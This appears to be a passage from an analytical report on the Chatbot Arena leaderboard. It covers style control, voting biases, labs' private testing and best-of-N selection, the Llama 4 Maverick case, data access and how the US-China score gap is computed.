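| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April preview) | 11 | 16 | 21 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 16 | 14 | 8 | 11 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |

The small models Grok-2 mini and GPT-4o mini had shared sixth place with much larger ones, but adjusting for length and formatting moved both below most of the frontier models of the time. Claude 3 Opus gained more from the formatting adjustment than from the length adjustment, although length has by far the larger effect per standard deviation. A model's shift also depends on how much its length and formatting differ from its rivals'. LMSYS says that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but in its table the model stayed sixth overall and rose only from fourth to third on hard prompts.

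By February 2026, the text board showed adjusted scores by default. Bets in Accrue's prediction market *Which company has the #1 AI model end of February* are settled using the board "set to default (style control on)". Polymarket Explorer's *Which company's AI will first hit 1550 on Chatbot Arena in 2026* uses the unadjusted scores, so bets on the Arena score can depend on different numbers. Arena publishes the text, vision, search and document boards with and without the adjustment. The AI Index uses the adjusted scores.

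### Tone and emoji

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too* added emoji and tone to the regression. Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled the tone of the answers on a five-step scale. In this version, the effect of length was 0.238, close to the 2024 figure.

| Feature | Effect with length and formatting included | Effect without them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Very positive tone | +0.029 | +0.042 |
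| Positive | +0.015 | +0.026 |
| Neutral | −0.026 | −0.046 |
| Negative | −0.043 | −0.052 |
| Very negative | −0.003 | +0.001 |
| Number of emoji | −0.004 | −0.005 |

Voters liked warm answers and cared little about emoji. The tone effects shrank when the regression included length and formatting, which suggests that cheerful answers also tended to be longer or more heavily formatted. Under the full adjustment, xAI's Grok 3 and the experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell, while the more subdued Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose.

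The effect of tone looks larger in the raw win rates. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, which would be a 98-point gap between two models. But raw win rates don't account for which models wrote the answers, and newer models were both stronger and more expressive, so much of the gap is probably not due to tone. Very negative answers beat merely negative ones 65% of the time. Arena thinks this reflects prompts such as "Roast me", which ask for an insult.

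### Position and the company behind the conversation

Votes from converted one-model chats are biased towards the left-hand answer and towards the company whose model handled the earlier conversation. Arena also adds regression terms to account for these two biases on the text, vision, search and document boards.

The preference for the left answer seems specific to the converted chats. In a sample of 128,317 ordinary Arena battles from 2024 and 2025, the left answer won 34% of votes and the right answer 35%. In the converted chats, people may pick the first answer they read because they are in the middle of a conversation and want to carry on.

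Position bias has little effect on ratings if each model appears on the left half the time. Suppose model A is 100 points stronger than model B, and appearing on the left is worth 50 points. A would win 70.3% of its battles on the left and 57.1% on the right, or 63.7% overall. That win rate implies a lead of 98 points.

Same-company bias gives popular companies a net advantage, because people choose their models in one-model chats. Suppose people choose company X's models for 30% of these chats and company Y's for 10%, and the bonus for a matching company is 50 points. X would then gain about 10 points over Y in the converted battles without giving better answers.

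The drop in Gemini scores when LMArena counted later votes in a conversation was probably an early form of this. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports that the winning answer from one vote became the context for the next battle, and that scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell less when that answer also came from a Gemini model. Results for OpenAI's models were mixed.

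It is debatable whether this is a bias. Someone who chose to chat with Claude may like Claude's answers, in which case the vote is sincere but comes from a self-selected voter. Removing the effect makes sense for a ranking meant to represent all users, since the popularity of a company's chatbot shouldn't raise its models' scores.

### Style in search and in longer conversations

In August 2025, Arena noticed that style affected search votes differently from ordinary chat votes. It made the unadjusted ranking the default on the search board while it studied the difference. It didn't say which features behaved differently, but people may want shorter answers when they look up a fact, such as a football score, than when they ask for an explanation.

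The same problem could exist within the text board, where style control uses one set of effects for all prompts. LMArena found that these effects were fairly stable over time, but effects with stable averages can still differ between prompts and users. *What Wins a Vote* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) studied 137,293 French-language votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government, and found that bold text had a substantially weaker link to winning in conversations with several turns than in those with one. Users decide whether to continue a conversation, so this difference could reflect the type of user or question instead of the length of the conversation.

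Waiting time may also influence votes. Scale AI's rival arena adjusts for how long answers take to load, as well as for their length and formatting, according to the company's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*. Arena's original style control did not include loading time among its four features.

### Does style control remove too much?

Style can be part of a good answer. Numbered steps make a recipe easier to follow, and a worked solution to a maths problem is longer but more useful than a bare result. If voters prefer longer answers for that reason, style control removes credit for real quality. LMSYS acknowledged this in 2024 and planned randomised trials to test it, since the regression only shows that longer answers win more often, not why.

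One way to test the correction is to check whether adjusted scores agree better with independent tests of ability. The French data provide the larger test. Adjusting for five formatting features changed some positions a great deal:

| Model | Raw rank | Rank after formatting control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Medium | 2 | 15 |
| Mistral Large | 3 | 24 |
| Mistral Small | 9 | 33 |
| GPT-5.3 | 45 | 27 |

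Mistral AI has two of the top three places on the raw ranking, but after the adjustment it looks like a lab in the middle of the field. Ranks exaggerate the change, since the raw and adjusted ratings of the 116 models had a correlation of 0.985. Still, the example shows how a lab's house style can affect several of its models at once. When Zilinskas and colleagues also adjusted for length, readability, vocabulary and sentence structure, 36 models moved by at least ten places. They found no sign in comparisons with outside benchmarks that the adjusted rankings measured capability better, and they recommend publishing both the raw and adjusted rankings.

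*RSI Arena* (2026) reached a similar result with ten models and 795 votes. Style control narrowed the spread between the highest and lowest scores by 43%, from 365 points to 208, but the correlation with benchmark results was 0.73 without it and 0.72 with it. The benchmarks therefore give no reason to prefer either set of scores, though ten models are too few to detect a modest improvement.

### Does it remove too little?

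Style control can adjust only for what it measures. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) examined how strongly various traits were linked to winning an Arena vote, with positive numbers for traits that voters rewarded:

| Trait of the answer | Strength |
| --- | --- |
| More structured formatting | 0.17 |
| More verbose | 0.16 |
| More factually correct | 0.11 |
| More confident statements | 0.10 |
| Admits limitations or uncertainty more | −0.05 |
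| More avoidant tone | −0.07 |

Confidence was linked to winning almost as strongly as correctness was, and voters tended to penalise admissions of uncertainty. Style control does not correct for either effect, so a lab that trains its models to say when they are unsure may score lower even on the adjusted leaderboard.

The list of controlled features also omits flattery, although sentiment control may catch some of it. One of LMArena's examples of a very positive tone begins by calling a trivia question "very specific and delightful". The French study found another trait that is not controlled for, variety of vocabulary. An increase of one standard deviation in this trait was associated with 16.8% higher odds of winning, or about 27 points. Vocabulary variety was almost unrelated to length, so controlling for length would not remove this association. It is unclear whether varied vocabulary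 is only a matter of style or a sign of a better answer.

In *RSI Arena*, the correlation between a model's typical answer length and its score fell only from 0.78 to 0.72 after style control. The models that wrote more may have been better, or the style control may have been incomplete.

### How much correctness counts

The most direct evidence on accuracy comes from *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026). A language model, GLM 5.2, scored the accuracy of every answer in the 128,317 battles from 0 to 10. The paper then estimates how much votes depended on accuracy, 13 style features and which model wrote the answer. Accuracy mattered most, but style also mattered, and users differed widely in how much they valued accuracy, length and features such as tables.

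This result is favorable to Arena, with two qualifications. A second AI judge, Claude Opus 4.8, agreed with GLM 5.2 on an estimated 81% of answers when the researchers sorted scores into low, middle and high. Their statistical model assumes that a less accurate answer is never better, other things equal, so it could not have detected voters rewarding errors.

The result seems to conflict with *Feedback Forensics*, where formatting was more strongly linked to winning than correctness was. Both could be right, because accuracy can matter a great deal when answers differ in it and still decide relatively few votes. In Fradkin's data, 40% of answers got a perfect accuracy score, so in many battles voters probably had little difference in accuracy to notice, whereas two answers nearly always differ in length or layout.

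In a test of 100 search battles, *Search Arena* (2025) found that three experts and the original voters agreed 68% of the time when ties were left out, compared with 50% for random voting. Voters were clearly not choosing at random, but the disagreements could reflect mistakes or differences in taste.

Fradkin and colleagues also used their estimates to simulate a service that picks, from ten models' answers to each prompt, the one the user would like best. Its choices would beat Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers 65% of the time, equivalent to a 108-point lead, even though the models it picked had a lower average benchmark score (63 against 70). In another simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers beat its ordinary ones 68% of the time, equivalent to a 131-point lead, when its instructions described the user's tastes.

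These predictions come from a statistical model and depend on knowing each user's tastes. A lab facing anonymous Arena voters can only tailor its model to average tastes, so it would gain less. But the second simulation compares a model with itself, so a large preference gap is possible without any difference in underlying ability.

### A 20-point lead that changes sign

Suppose models A and B meet 1,000 times, and A usually writes the longer answer:

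| Battles | Number | A's share of the vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A's answer is longer | 900 | 54% |
| B's answer is longer | 100 | 43% |
| All | 1,000 | 52.9% |

Without style control, A's 52.9% gives it a lead of 20 points. To adjust for length, convert the first two rows into points: 54% is a lead of 28 for A, and 43% is a deficit of 49. When A's answer is longer, its result is the strength gap plus the length effect. When B's is longer, it is the strength gap minus the length effect. The two equations are

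$$\text{gap} + \text{length} = 28 \qquad \text{gap} - \text{length} = -49$$

Adding them gives a strength gap of about −10.5, and subtracting them gives a length effect of about 38.5. With style control, B leads by about 11 points on the same votes.

A loses to B when B's answer is longer, and by a wider margin than it wins when its own is longer. The regression therefore attributes A's overall lead to its longer answers. In practice, Arena estimates the length effect from all its battles, so the estimate doesn't depend on only 100 votes. This method assumes that length has the same effect on votes for every pair of models.

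The true order depends on why voters liked the longer answers. The adjustment took 31 points from A. If half of the length effect reflects useful detail and half is bias, A should lose only about 15 points and would still lead by 5. B is ahead only if more than about two-thirds of the effect is bias. But if A's answers also sound more confident, and that is worth 10 points, B would be ahead by 5 even in the half-and-half case. Ordinary battles can't narrow this down, but an experiment that showed voters the same content at different lengths, or with and without formatting, could help.

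Leading labs are often separated by about 20 points or less. Anthropic led OpenAI by 22 points in March 2026, and in September Arena listed the best models from Anthropic, Meta and Google at 1,506, 1,500 and 1,493. By the 2024 estimate, a model would gain 20 points if its answers were longer on average by less than half a standard deviation. A 20-point lead that appears in only one version of the board is therefore weak evidence that the leading lab's answers are better in substance. A lead that appears in both versions is stronger evidence, though unmeasured traits such as confidence could still explain it.

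The 39-point American lead over China is harder to attribute to style, because the AI Index had already adjusted it for length and formatting. To account for the whole lead, unmeasured traits would have to favour the American model, on average across all its battles, by almost as much as a full standard deviation of length did in 2024. If they favoured the Chinese model instead, the lead in substance would be larger than 39 points.

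## Private testing, data access and other ways to raise a score

A lab can find out which traits voters reward by putting several versions of a model on Arena under codenames and comparing their scores. It can then release the highest scorer. Arena has had rules for testing unreleased models since March 2024. As LMSYS (2024) set them out, a company could enter such a model anonymously and then privately receive its rating, along with a sample of up to 20% of the votes.

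*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) investigated how labs had used this option and what else might skew the scores. Eight of its 13 authors worked at Cohere, an AI company with models on the leaderboard. They disclose this and say they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models was getting few battles.

### How many versions labs tested

The study covers 243 models from 42 companies and research groups between January 2024 and April 2025. Arena's public data leave out private tests, so Singh and colleagues looked for them with a script that started 5,864 battles from January to March 2025 and asked the models who had made them. Arena discards such battles, so these votes should not have affected the scores.

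| Company | Private versions on the main arena | Including the vision arena |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | 27 | 43 |
| Google | 10 | 10 |
| Amazon | 7 | 7 |
| Cohere | 4 | 6 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 3 |
| Nvidia | 2 | 2 |
| xAI, Reka, Alibaba, StepFun | 1 each | 1 each |

Cohere's four main-arena versions were part of the study. The script found no private versions from academic labs and could not trace another 14 models to any company. The counts are approximate because models sometimes misidentify their maker. The three months ended just before Meta released Llama 4, so Meta's total is probably higher than in an ordinary quarter.

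Singh and colleagues suspect that the practice began earlier. Google took first place on 14 November 2024, OpenAI on 20 November and Google again, with a different model, on 21 November. They argue that a lab is unlikely to top the board twice in a week unless it is testing several versions at once. The evidence is circumstantial, but it is hard to think of a more natural explanation.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" calls private testing an undisclosed policy that favoured a few companies. Arena replied that the policy had been public since March 2024, that any company could submit as many versions as the system could handle, and that big labs submit more because they build more. Arena also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI.

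Both accounts are partly true. The 2024 rules described private testing, but in the same reply, Arena promised that a future version would "explicitly state" that companies may test multiple variants, which implies that the existing rules did not. A small lab could have read them without realising that a competitor might enter 27 versions.

### What picking the best version adds

Suppose a lab tests 50 identical copies of a model and collects 3,000 votes on each. Each score would have a standard error of about 6.3 points. The highest of 50 random draws is on average 2.25 standard errors above the mean, so the best copy would score about 14 points too high by chance.

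Singh and colleagues get 17.7 points for the same case because they use an approximation that overestimates for numbers this small. Arena simulated the case with its own data and got about 11. Ties may account for most of the remaining difference, since a 30% share of ties would reduce the 14 points to 12. So the two sides roughly agree on how much luck adds to a score.

They disagree about what happens when the versions differ, as they normally do. A lab might train one version on more conversations and another on more code, and voters might really prefer one of them. If the versions' true strengths have a standard deviation of s points and the standard error of each score is σ, the best of N versions should score above the average version by

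$$e_N \sqrt{s^2 + \sigma^2}$$

where $e_N$ is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws (1.54 for 10 versions, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50). A fraction s²/(s² + σ²) of that lead is real, in the sense that new voters would also prefer the chosen version. The rest is luck. For 50 versions with 3,000 votes each:

| Spread of true strengths (s) | Lead of the best score | Part that lasts | Part due to luck |
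| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| 5 | 18 | 7 | 11 |
| 10 | 27 | 19 | 8 |
| 20 | 47 | 43 | 4 |

As the versions become more different, the total gain grows and the share due to luck falls.

The latest version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives inconsistent figures for the gain from private testing. One passage says about 100 points for testing 10 versions, and another says about 50 points for testing 20. An appendix repeats the second figure, which also matches the paper's approximate formula if the spread is 20 points. A gain of 100 points from 10 versions would require a spread of at least 45. The 100-point figure is probably left over from an earlier draft, since Arena disputes a claim of more than 100 points in its reply.

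Arena objected that the size of the simulated gain depended entirely on a spread the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. The criticism is fair, because the 20 points are an illustration and nobody has published a measurement of how much a lab's candidate versions typically differ.

Singh and colleagues tried the strategy on the real site in March 2025. They submitted two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a small Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had an interval of about ±21, so the interval for the difference is about ±30, and the 17-point gap is well within the range of chance, as Arena also pointed out. A lab that released the higher-scoring copy would gain only half the gap, about 8 points, over the average of the two.

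They then submitted two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models ranked between them. The 38-point gap is only just significant, since its interval is about ±34. After subtracting the noise, the gap implies a spread of about 24 points, close to the 20 in the simulation. This is only weak support for the simulation's figure because it comes from one pair of versions made by one company.

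In *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note accompanying its reply, Arena argues that the effect of luck disappears as new votes arrive, and that real differences between versions are not a problem because a benchmark is partly meant to find the best one.

If Arena keeps the pre-release votes in the calculation, a 14-point lead due to luck in 3,000 votes shrinks to about 9 points after 2,000 new votes and to about 1 point after 27,000. If it dropped those votes on release day, the luck would disappear at once, but the new score would start with a wide confidence interval.

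Arena's argument about real differences works for someone choosing a chatbot, because the score describes the version that people can use, and voters do prefer it. The argument works less well for comparing labs, because a lab's score depends partly on how many versions it tried. In one simulation by Singh and colleagues, a lab whose models were weaker on average ranked above a stronger lab by testing several versions while the stronger lab entered only one.

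Singh and colleagues point out that a model's final candidate versions usually perform at a similar level overall, but each is better at different tasks. Differences in their Arena scores therefore probably come largely from style and from how well each version suits the prompts Arena's visitors submit. Style control removes only some of these differences.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta's Llama 4 Maverick is the best-known example of a version built to please voters. Meta released the open-weight model in April 2025 and cited a score that put it second on Arena's text board. The conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes an unnamed provider that tested 27 private versions before making public one that ranked second.

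The model in second place was Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, which was different from the version people could download. Meta's announcement had referred to it as an experimental chat version. When users noticed the difference, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles and added the downloadable version to the site. LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that the experimental model was customised to optimise for human preference, and that Meta's interpretation of the policy did not match what LMArena expected from companies (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Meta told reporters that the experimental model was a chat-optimised version it had been trying out. Press reports that month put the downloadable version in 32nd place.

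Luck can't explain a fall of 30 places, because picking the best of 27 identical models would add only about 13 points if each received 3,000 votes. The two versions presumably shared most of their training, so much of the gap must come from how Meta adapted the experimental one for conversation. Its score also dropped when Arena adjusted for tone, length and formatting, which suggests that some of its appeal was stylistic.

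Voters did prefer the experimental version's answers, so the case doesn't show that it was a bad model. The problem was that readers took its score as evidence about a different model and about Meta's position relative to other labs.

### Who receives the data

Labs also learn from battles what Arena's visitors ask. A company that hosts its own model receives every prompt Arena sends to that model. If another firm hosts the model, as is common with open-weight models, the lab may have to ask Arena for a sample. Singh and colleagues say such a lab could request 20% of the battles involving its models, including the votes.

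They estimated each company's share of the data from the number of battles its models had fought:

| Group | Share of Arena data |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 20.4% |
| Google | 19.2% |
| All companies with closed models | 61.4% |
| 83 open-weight models | 29.7% |
| 41 fully open-source models | 8.9% |

Arena disputed an earlier version of these numbers, in which open-source models had 8.8% of the data, and said the correct figure for open models was 40.9%. The 8.8% figure counts only models with fully open licences, while Arena's also includes open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma. In the table, the two open groups add up to 38.6%, so little disagreement remains.

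Part of the imbalance comes from how many models each company offers. During the three months of scraping, Google had 15 public models on the site's main and vision arenas and OpenAI had nine, while most others had five or fewer. Companies also get data from private versions. Cohere's share of the prompts rose from 5.9% with one version on the site to 19.4% with three.

Access to past prompts helps a lab more when future prompts resemble them. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-message prompts that Arena had sent to Cohere between November 2024 and April 2025. On average, 20% of a month's prompts were duplicates of others from that month. About 7% of the December prompts appeared again word for word in January, or 9% counting near-duplicates.

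LMArena says that around 70% of prompts each month are fresh, and concludes that no model can prepare for them however many variants a lab tests. That conclusion goes too far. A lab would gain little by memorising prompts, but it can pick the best-scoring of several variants without knowing the prompts, and it can learn which kinds of question are common. The mix can change quickly, and a lab that sees the change can train for it. According to Singh and colleagues, English fell from over 80% of prompts in April 2023 to nearly 50% in January 2025, and Russian rose from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024.

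### Training on Arena data

To estimate the benefit, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model, varying only the share of final training data that came from Arena battles. They compared the copies with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, the AI-judged test built from difficult Arena prompts, and also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

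| Arena data in the training mix | Win rate on ArenaHard | Implied gap to Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 23.5% | −205 points | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | −51 points | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | −1 point | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, which is the paper's "112%" performance gain. The model closed a gap of about 205 points, but its exam score did not improve.

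Arena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of prompts with no human votes, so the experiment is no evidence about scores on the live site. That seems too strong, given that ArenaHard's rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But a correlation across many models doesn't guarantee that a 205-point gain with an AI judge would be as large with human voters. If the judge gives higher scores to a style that is common in Arena data, training on that data would help more with the judge than with voters.

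The size of the gain also depends on the starting point. The model with no Arena data was far behind a similarly sized competitor, so it had a lot of room for easy improvements. A frontier lab already trains on large amounts of conversation, and companies with popular chatbots see many more prompts through their own products than through Arena. Singh and colleagues argue that their figure is conservative because some companies may have five to ten times more Arena data than the experiment used. Even if they do, the figure could overestimate the gain for a lab that has already made the easy improvements.

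The flat MMLU results also don't prove that the gain was specific to Arena, because a model can become much better at explaining things or following instructions without improving on a multiple-choice exam. A test of human preferences on another platform would separate general chat skill from skill at Arena.

### Unequal sampling and removed models

Arena shows some models more often than others. In the scraped battles, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 appeared in 34 of the 100 from 28 February 2025, and Google's codenamed "enigma" appeared in 52 of the 152 from 31 January, about 34% in both cases. The highest daily rate for any of Meta's models was 18%, and for the start-up Reka it was 3.3%.

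These comparisons exaggerate the differences, because they use the busiest day of each company's busiest model. A company with many models and several launches gets more chances at a high peak, just as a lab with many private versions gets more chances at a high score. GPT-4.5 was also new, and Arena gave new models extra battles so their scores would settle. Arena also said in its reply that it showed the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience.

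Now that Arena reweights pairings, extra battles shouldn't raise a model's expected score, but they do narrow its confidence interval and bring its maker more data. Rarely shown models lose out because their scores stay uncertain for longer.

Removing models also affects the ranking. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had few or no battles between 3 March and 23 April 2025, though the official list of retired models named only 47. About 88% of open-weight models and 89% of open-source ones had dropped out, compared with 80% of closed ones. The difference is real but modest, and most of the models that dropped out were old.

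A simulation in the paper shows how removing a model could distort scores. Four models compete in two phases, and the prompts shift from one type of task to another between them. If one model leaves after the first phase, the final ranking of the four differs from the ranking when all of them stay, because the departed model's results still count but reflect only the earlier mix of tasks. The simulated models are extreme, with one beating the departing model 90% of the time on the first type of task and 20% on the second. Arena's ranking of real models would move much less, although the effect should grow as its prompts shift towards coding.

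### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations in 2025. By October 2026, Arena had adopted some of them in its policy:

| Recommendation | Policy in October 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Publish the score of every version tested | Companies can withdraw unreleased models, and Arena sends them the results privately |
| Set a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time | Companies can test several versions, "subject to our system's constraints", with no published limit |
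| Remove closed and open models at equal rates | No such rule |
| Choose pairings that reduce uncertainty fastest | Every public model typically has the same chance of selection, with some adjustments |
| List every removed model | Arena keeps a public list |

Arena accepted the requests to be open about removals but declined those that would have ended best-of-N selection. It does stop companies from withdrawing a public model once testing has begun, so they can't hide a bad result after release.

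Arena also added rules that seem to respond to the Maverick case. To get a score on the board at launch, before general release, a company must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If Arena finds that they differ, it removes the score until it can test the released model. The model must also stay available for at least 30 days. These rules would have ruled out the experimental Maverick, but they don't prevent a company from tuning its released model to please voters.

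The remaining change concerns scores raised by luck. In its 2025 reply, Arena planned to mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived, but only when a company had tested more than 10 versions in parallel. Under the broader rule it introduced in September 2025, any model that Arena tested anonymously before release carries a "preliminary" tag until it has enough new votes, according to Arena's changelog. Arena has not said how many are enough. If the threshold is still 2,000 and the old votes still count toward the score, more than half of the boost from luck could remain when the tag comes off.

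Luck affects scores more when models have fewer votes. Arena can list a model after as few as 1,000 votes, though it typically waits for more. At 1,000 votes, the best of 27 identical versions would score about 22 points too high.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the April edition of the policy, also allowed a company to choose its model's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. A company could have used this to make its model's answers longer or warmer on Arena. The October edition no longer mentions this option.

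### Vote rigging

A company or a group of fans could also try to raise a score by voting dishonestly. Singh and colleagues cite several studies that found this feasible at low cost, because a determined voter can often work out which model wrote an answer. They did not look for such voting, and its feasibility is not evidence that any lab has done it. They note that Arena tells companies when testing begins and under what codename, which might make manipulation easier.

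The site already had checks against bots, limits on votes from one network address and a system for detecting malicious users. It has since added filters for prompts that try to reveal a model's identity and for unusual voting records. Outsiders can't easily judge how well these work, since the public datasets no longer contain the votes Arena has removed.

The site's growth should make dishonest votes less effective. According to Sacra, an investment research firm, monthly visitors doubled from 5 million in January 2026 to 10 million in June. A fixed number of dishonest votes has less effect on a model with 50,000 honest votes than on one with 3,000. New models and small boards are therefore the most exposed, and the order of the top places tends to attract the most attention there.

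### Selling evaluations to the labs on the board

LMArena's *AI Evaluations* announced Arena's paid service, which gives businesses, AI labs and developers analysis based on feedback from the site's users. The service's annualised revenue was $30 million in January 2026, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026), and more than tripled in the first half of the year.

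Sacra describes Arena's revenue as consumption-based, so Arena earns more when customers run more evaluations and collect more votes. This gives it a financial reason to encourage labs to test many versions. Arena has not published every private score or limited each lab to three versions, and either change could reduce its income as well as best-of-N selection.

This doesn't show that money influenced the policy. Arena allowed private testing in 2024, when it was still a research project, and gave the same reasons then as now. The data that Singh and colleagues used end in April 2025, the month Arena became a company, so they don't cover the period after it began selling evaluations. Arena also has a strong reason to protect its credibility, because labs pay for its data partly because of the public leaderboard's reputation. Arena's FAQ says private testing benefits the public because labs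 have always compared versions privately, and now ordinary users can influence the choice.

A useful safeguard would be to publish, next to each score, how many versions the company had tested. This would take Arena little effort and would not reveal any company's failed experiments. Singh and colleagues also asked for this when they argued for publishing every score.

### Which labs and countries gain

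Luck from best-of-N selection mostly cancels out between labs that test on a similar scale. At 3,000 votes per version, the best of 27 identical models gains about 13 points and the best of 10 gains about 10, a difference of about 3 points. A lab that enters a single version is at a disadvantage of about 13 points to a lab that tests 27, at least until new votes arrive.

Real differences between versions produce larger and more lasting gaps. With a spread of 20 points, a lab would permanently gain about 38 points from testing 27 versions, about 29 from testing 10, and nothing from testing one. This probably matters little between Google and Meta, but a good deal between either of them and a small lab or university.

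The advantage from private testing in early 2025 would have gone to American firms. Of the private versions on the main arena that the script could trace to a company, 50 came from American firms, more than half of them from Meta, and two came from Chinese firms. The script traced none to DeepSeek or to Anthropic, the top American lab in the AI Index a year later, though some of the 14 untraced models could have come from either.

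Selection could therefore have either inflated or reduced the 39-point American lead in March 2026. If versions again have a spread of 20 points, and Anthropic had picked the best of 20 versions of Claude Opus 4.6 while the Chinese lab entered only one model, selection would account for about 36 of the 39 points. If the roles were reversed, the lead between typical versions would be about 75 points. Arena doesn't publish how many versions either lab tested, so readers can't rule out either case. The spread of 20 may also be too large, and with a spread of 5, selection would change the lead by only about 6 points.

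The effect of data access on the two countries is harder to estimate. Open-weight models received less data than closed ones, and many of the strongest Chinese models are open-weight. But Chinese labs such as Alibaba and DeepSeek also run their models on their own servers, and when Arena uses those servers, the labs see all the prompts.

A recent change to the listing rules may matter more. In April 2026, a model qualified for the public board if the public could reach it through an API. By October, the API had to be "global". A strong model available only inside China would no longer qualify, which would lower the best Chinese score on the board even if Chinese labs' capabilities had not changed.

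## How a gap between labs or countries is computed from model scores

The usual way to turn Arena's model scores into a gap between two companies or two countries is to take each side's highest-scoring public model and subtract:

$$\text{gap} = \max_{i \in A} \text{score}_i - \max_{j \in B} \text{score}_j$$

The AI Index's chart of American and Chinese models includes only the highest-scoring model in any given month, according to a note by BOND, an investment firm that reprinted the chart. This rule makes sense for someone who wants the best chatbot available, since they need only one. But it means the gap depends on a single entry from each country, and several things besides progress can change that entry.

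### What changes the top entry

One is reasoning effort, meaning how long a model works on a problem before it answers. Arena often lists the same model at several effort levels as separate entries, and the best-model rule uses whichever scores highest. This matters little on the text board. In IT之家's digest for 7 September 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,505 points at high effort and 1,498 in its ordinary version, and Opus 4.7 had 1,502 and 1,494.

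On the code board, a model's effort setting can decide which country leads. In early August, IT之家 listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 first at maximum effort with 1,705 points, 29 ahead of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. At high effort, Opus 5 had 1,669 points. If Arena had listed only the high-effort version, China would have led by 7 points.

The number of entries a lab has on a board also affects the gap. On 6 September, Anthropic held seven of the top ten places on the text board with five models, two of which appeared twice. Each extra entry gives a lab another chance at a lucky score, much as in best-of-N selection. The luck fades as public models collect more votes, so the effect is largest on boards with few votes. On Arena's French-language text board of 21 December 2025, a Baidu model ranked first with 1,503 points from 179 votes, and a Google model ranked second with 1,502 from 425. Under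 the best-model rule, China therefore led the United States in French by one point, with an uncertainty of plus or minus 56 points.

Listing dates probably have the largest influence on the gap from week to week. In mid-July, the best Chinese model on the text board was 30 points behind the leader. Arena added Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max on 2 August, and the gap fell to 13 points. That first score came from only 3,327 votes, and by 22 November the model was 20 points behind the same Claude model that had led in August.

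The gap on the code board changed even more in November. IT之家 reported that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 151 points on the 15th. A week later the gap was 73, because Arena had listed Alibaba's Qwen4 Max at 1,751 and the leader's score had fallen by 14 points. IT之家 did not yet include Qwen4 Max among the Chinese models it reported on the text board, so that week's 39-point text gap left out Alibaba's newest model.

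A lab can also change a model without changing its name. If half of a model's votes came from a version scoring 1,480 and half from one scoring 1,510, the board would show about 1,495, which describes neither version. Labs can avoid this by dating their releases, as Alibaba did with "Qwen3.8-Max-0902". Arena can also restart the count, as it did for Claude Fable 5 on four boards in July, though its changelog doesn't include a reason. In the same week, IT之家 reported that Fable 5 had dropped from first to fifth in Arena's coding ranking. That ranking seems to belong to the text board, where Arena did not restart the count, so the drop may be unrelated. Fable 5 was back in first place by early August.

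Finally, a lab's strongest model may not be on the board at all, because Arena ranks only models that the public can use or soon will. Its changelog up to 26 October lists none of Anthropic's Claude Mythos models, for example. If lab A's best internal model is worth $u_A$ points more than its best public one, and lab B's is worth $u_B$ more, then

$$\text{full gap} = \text{public gap} + (u_A - u_B)$$

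If both labs hold back the same amount, the public gap is accurate. Nobody outside the labs knows how much each one holds back. A lab that releases quickly will look stronger than one that tests its models for longer.

### The American lead over China, 2023 to 2026

The table applies the best-model rule to the text board. The figures come from several publications, because no single one covers the whole period.

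| Date | Best American model | Best Chinese model | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2023 | GPT-4 (March version), 1,322 | ChatGLM-6B | about 300 |
| January 2024 | not named | not named | 103 |
| February 2025 | OpenAI o1, 1,405 | DeepSeek-R1, 1,400 | 5 |
| 25 June 2025 | Google's best, 1,477 | DeepSeek's best, 1,424 | 53 |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, 1,503 | Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, 1,464 | 39 |
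| 12 July 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 1,505 | Qwen3.7-Max-Preview, 1,475 | 30 |
| 2 August 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 1,509 | Qwen3.8-Max, 1,496 | 13 |
| 6 September 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 1,507 | Kimi K3, 1,489 | 18 |
| 18 October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon, 1,525 | Kimi K3, 1,488 | 37 |
| 15 November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon, 1,526 | Kimi K3, 1,487 | 39 |
| 22 November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon, 1,527 | Kimi K3, 1,488 | 39 |

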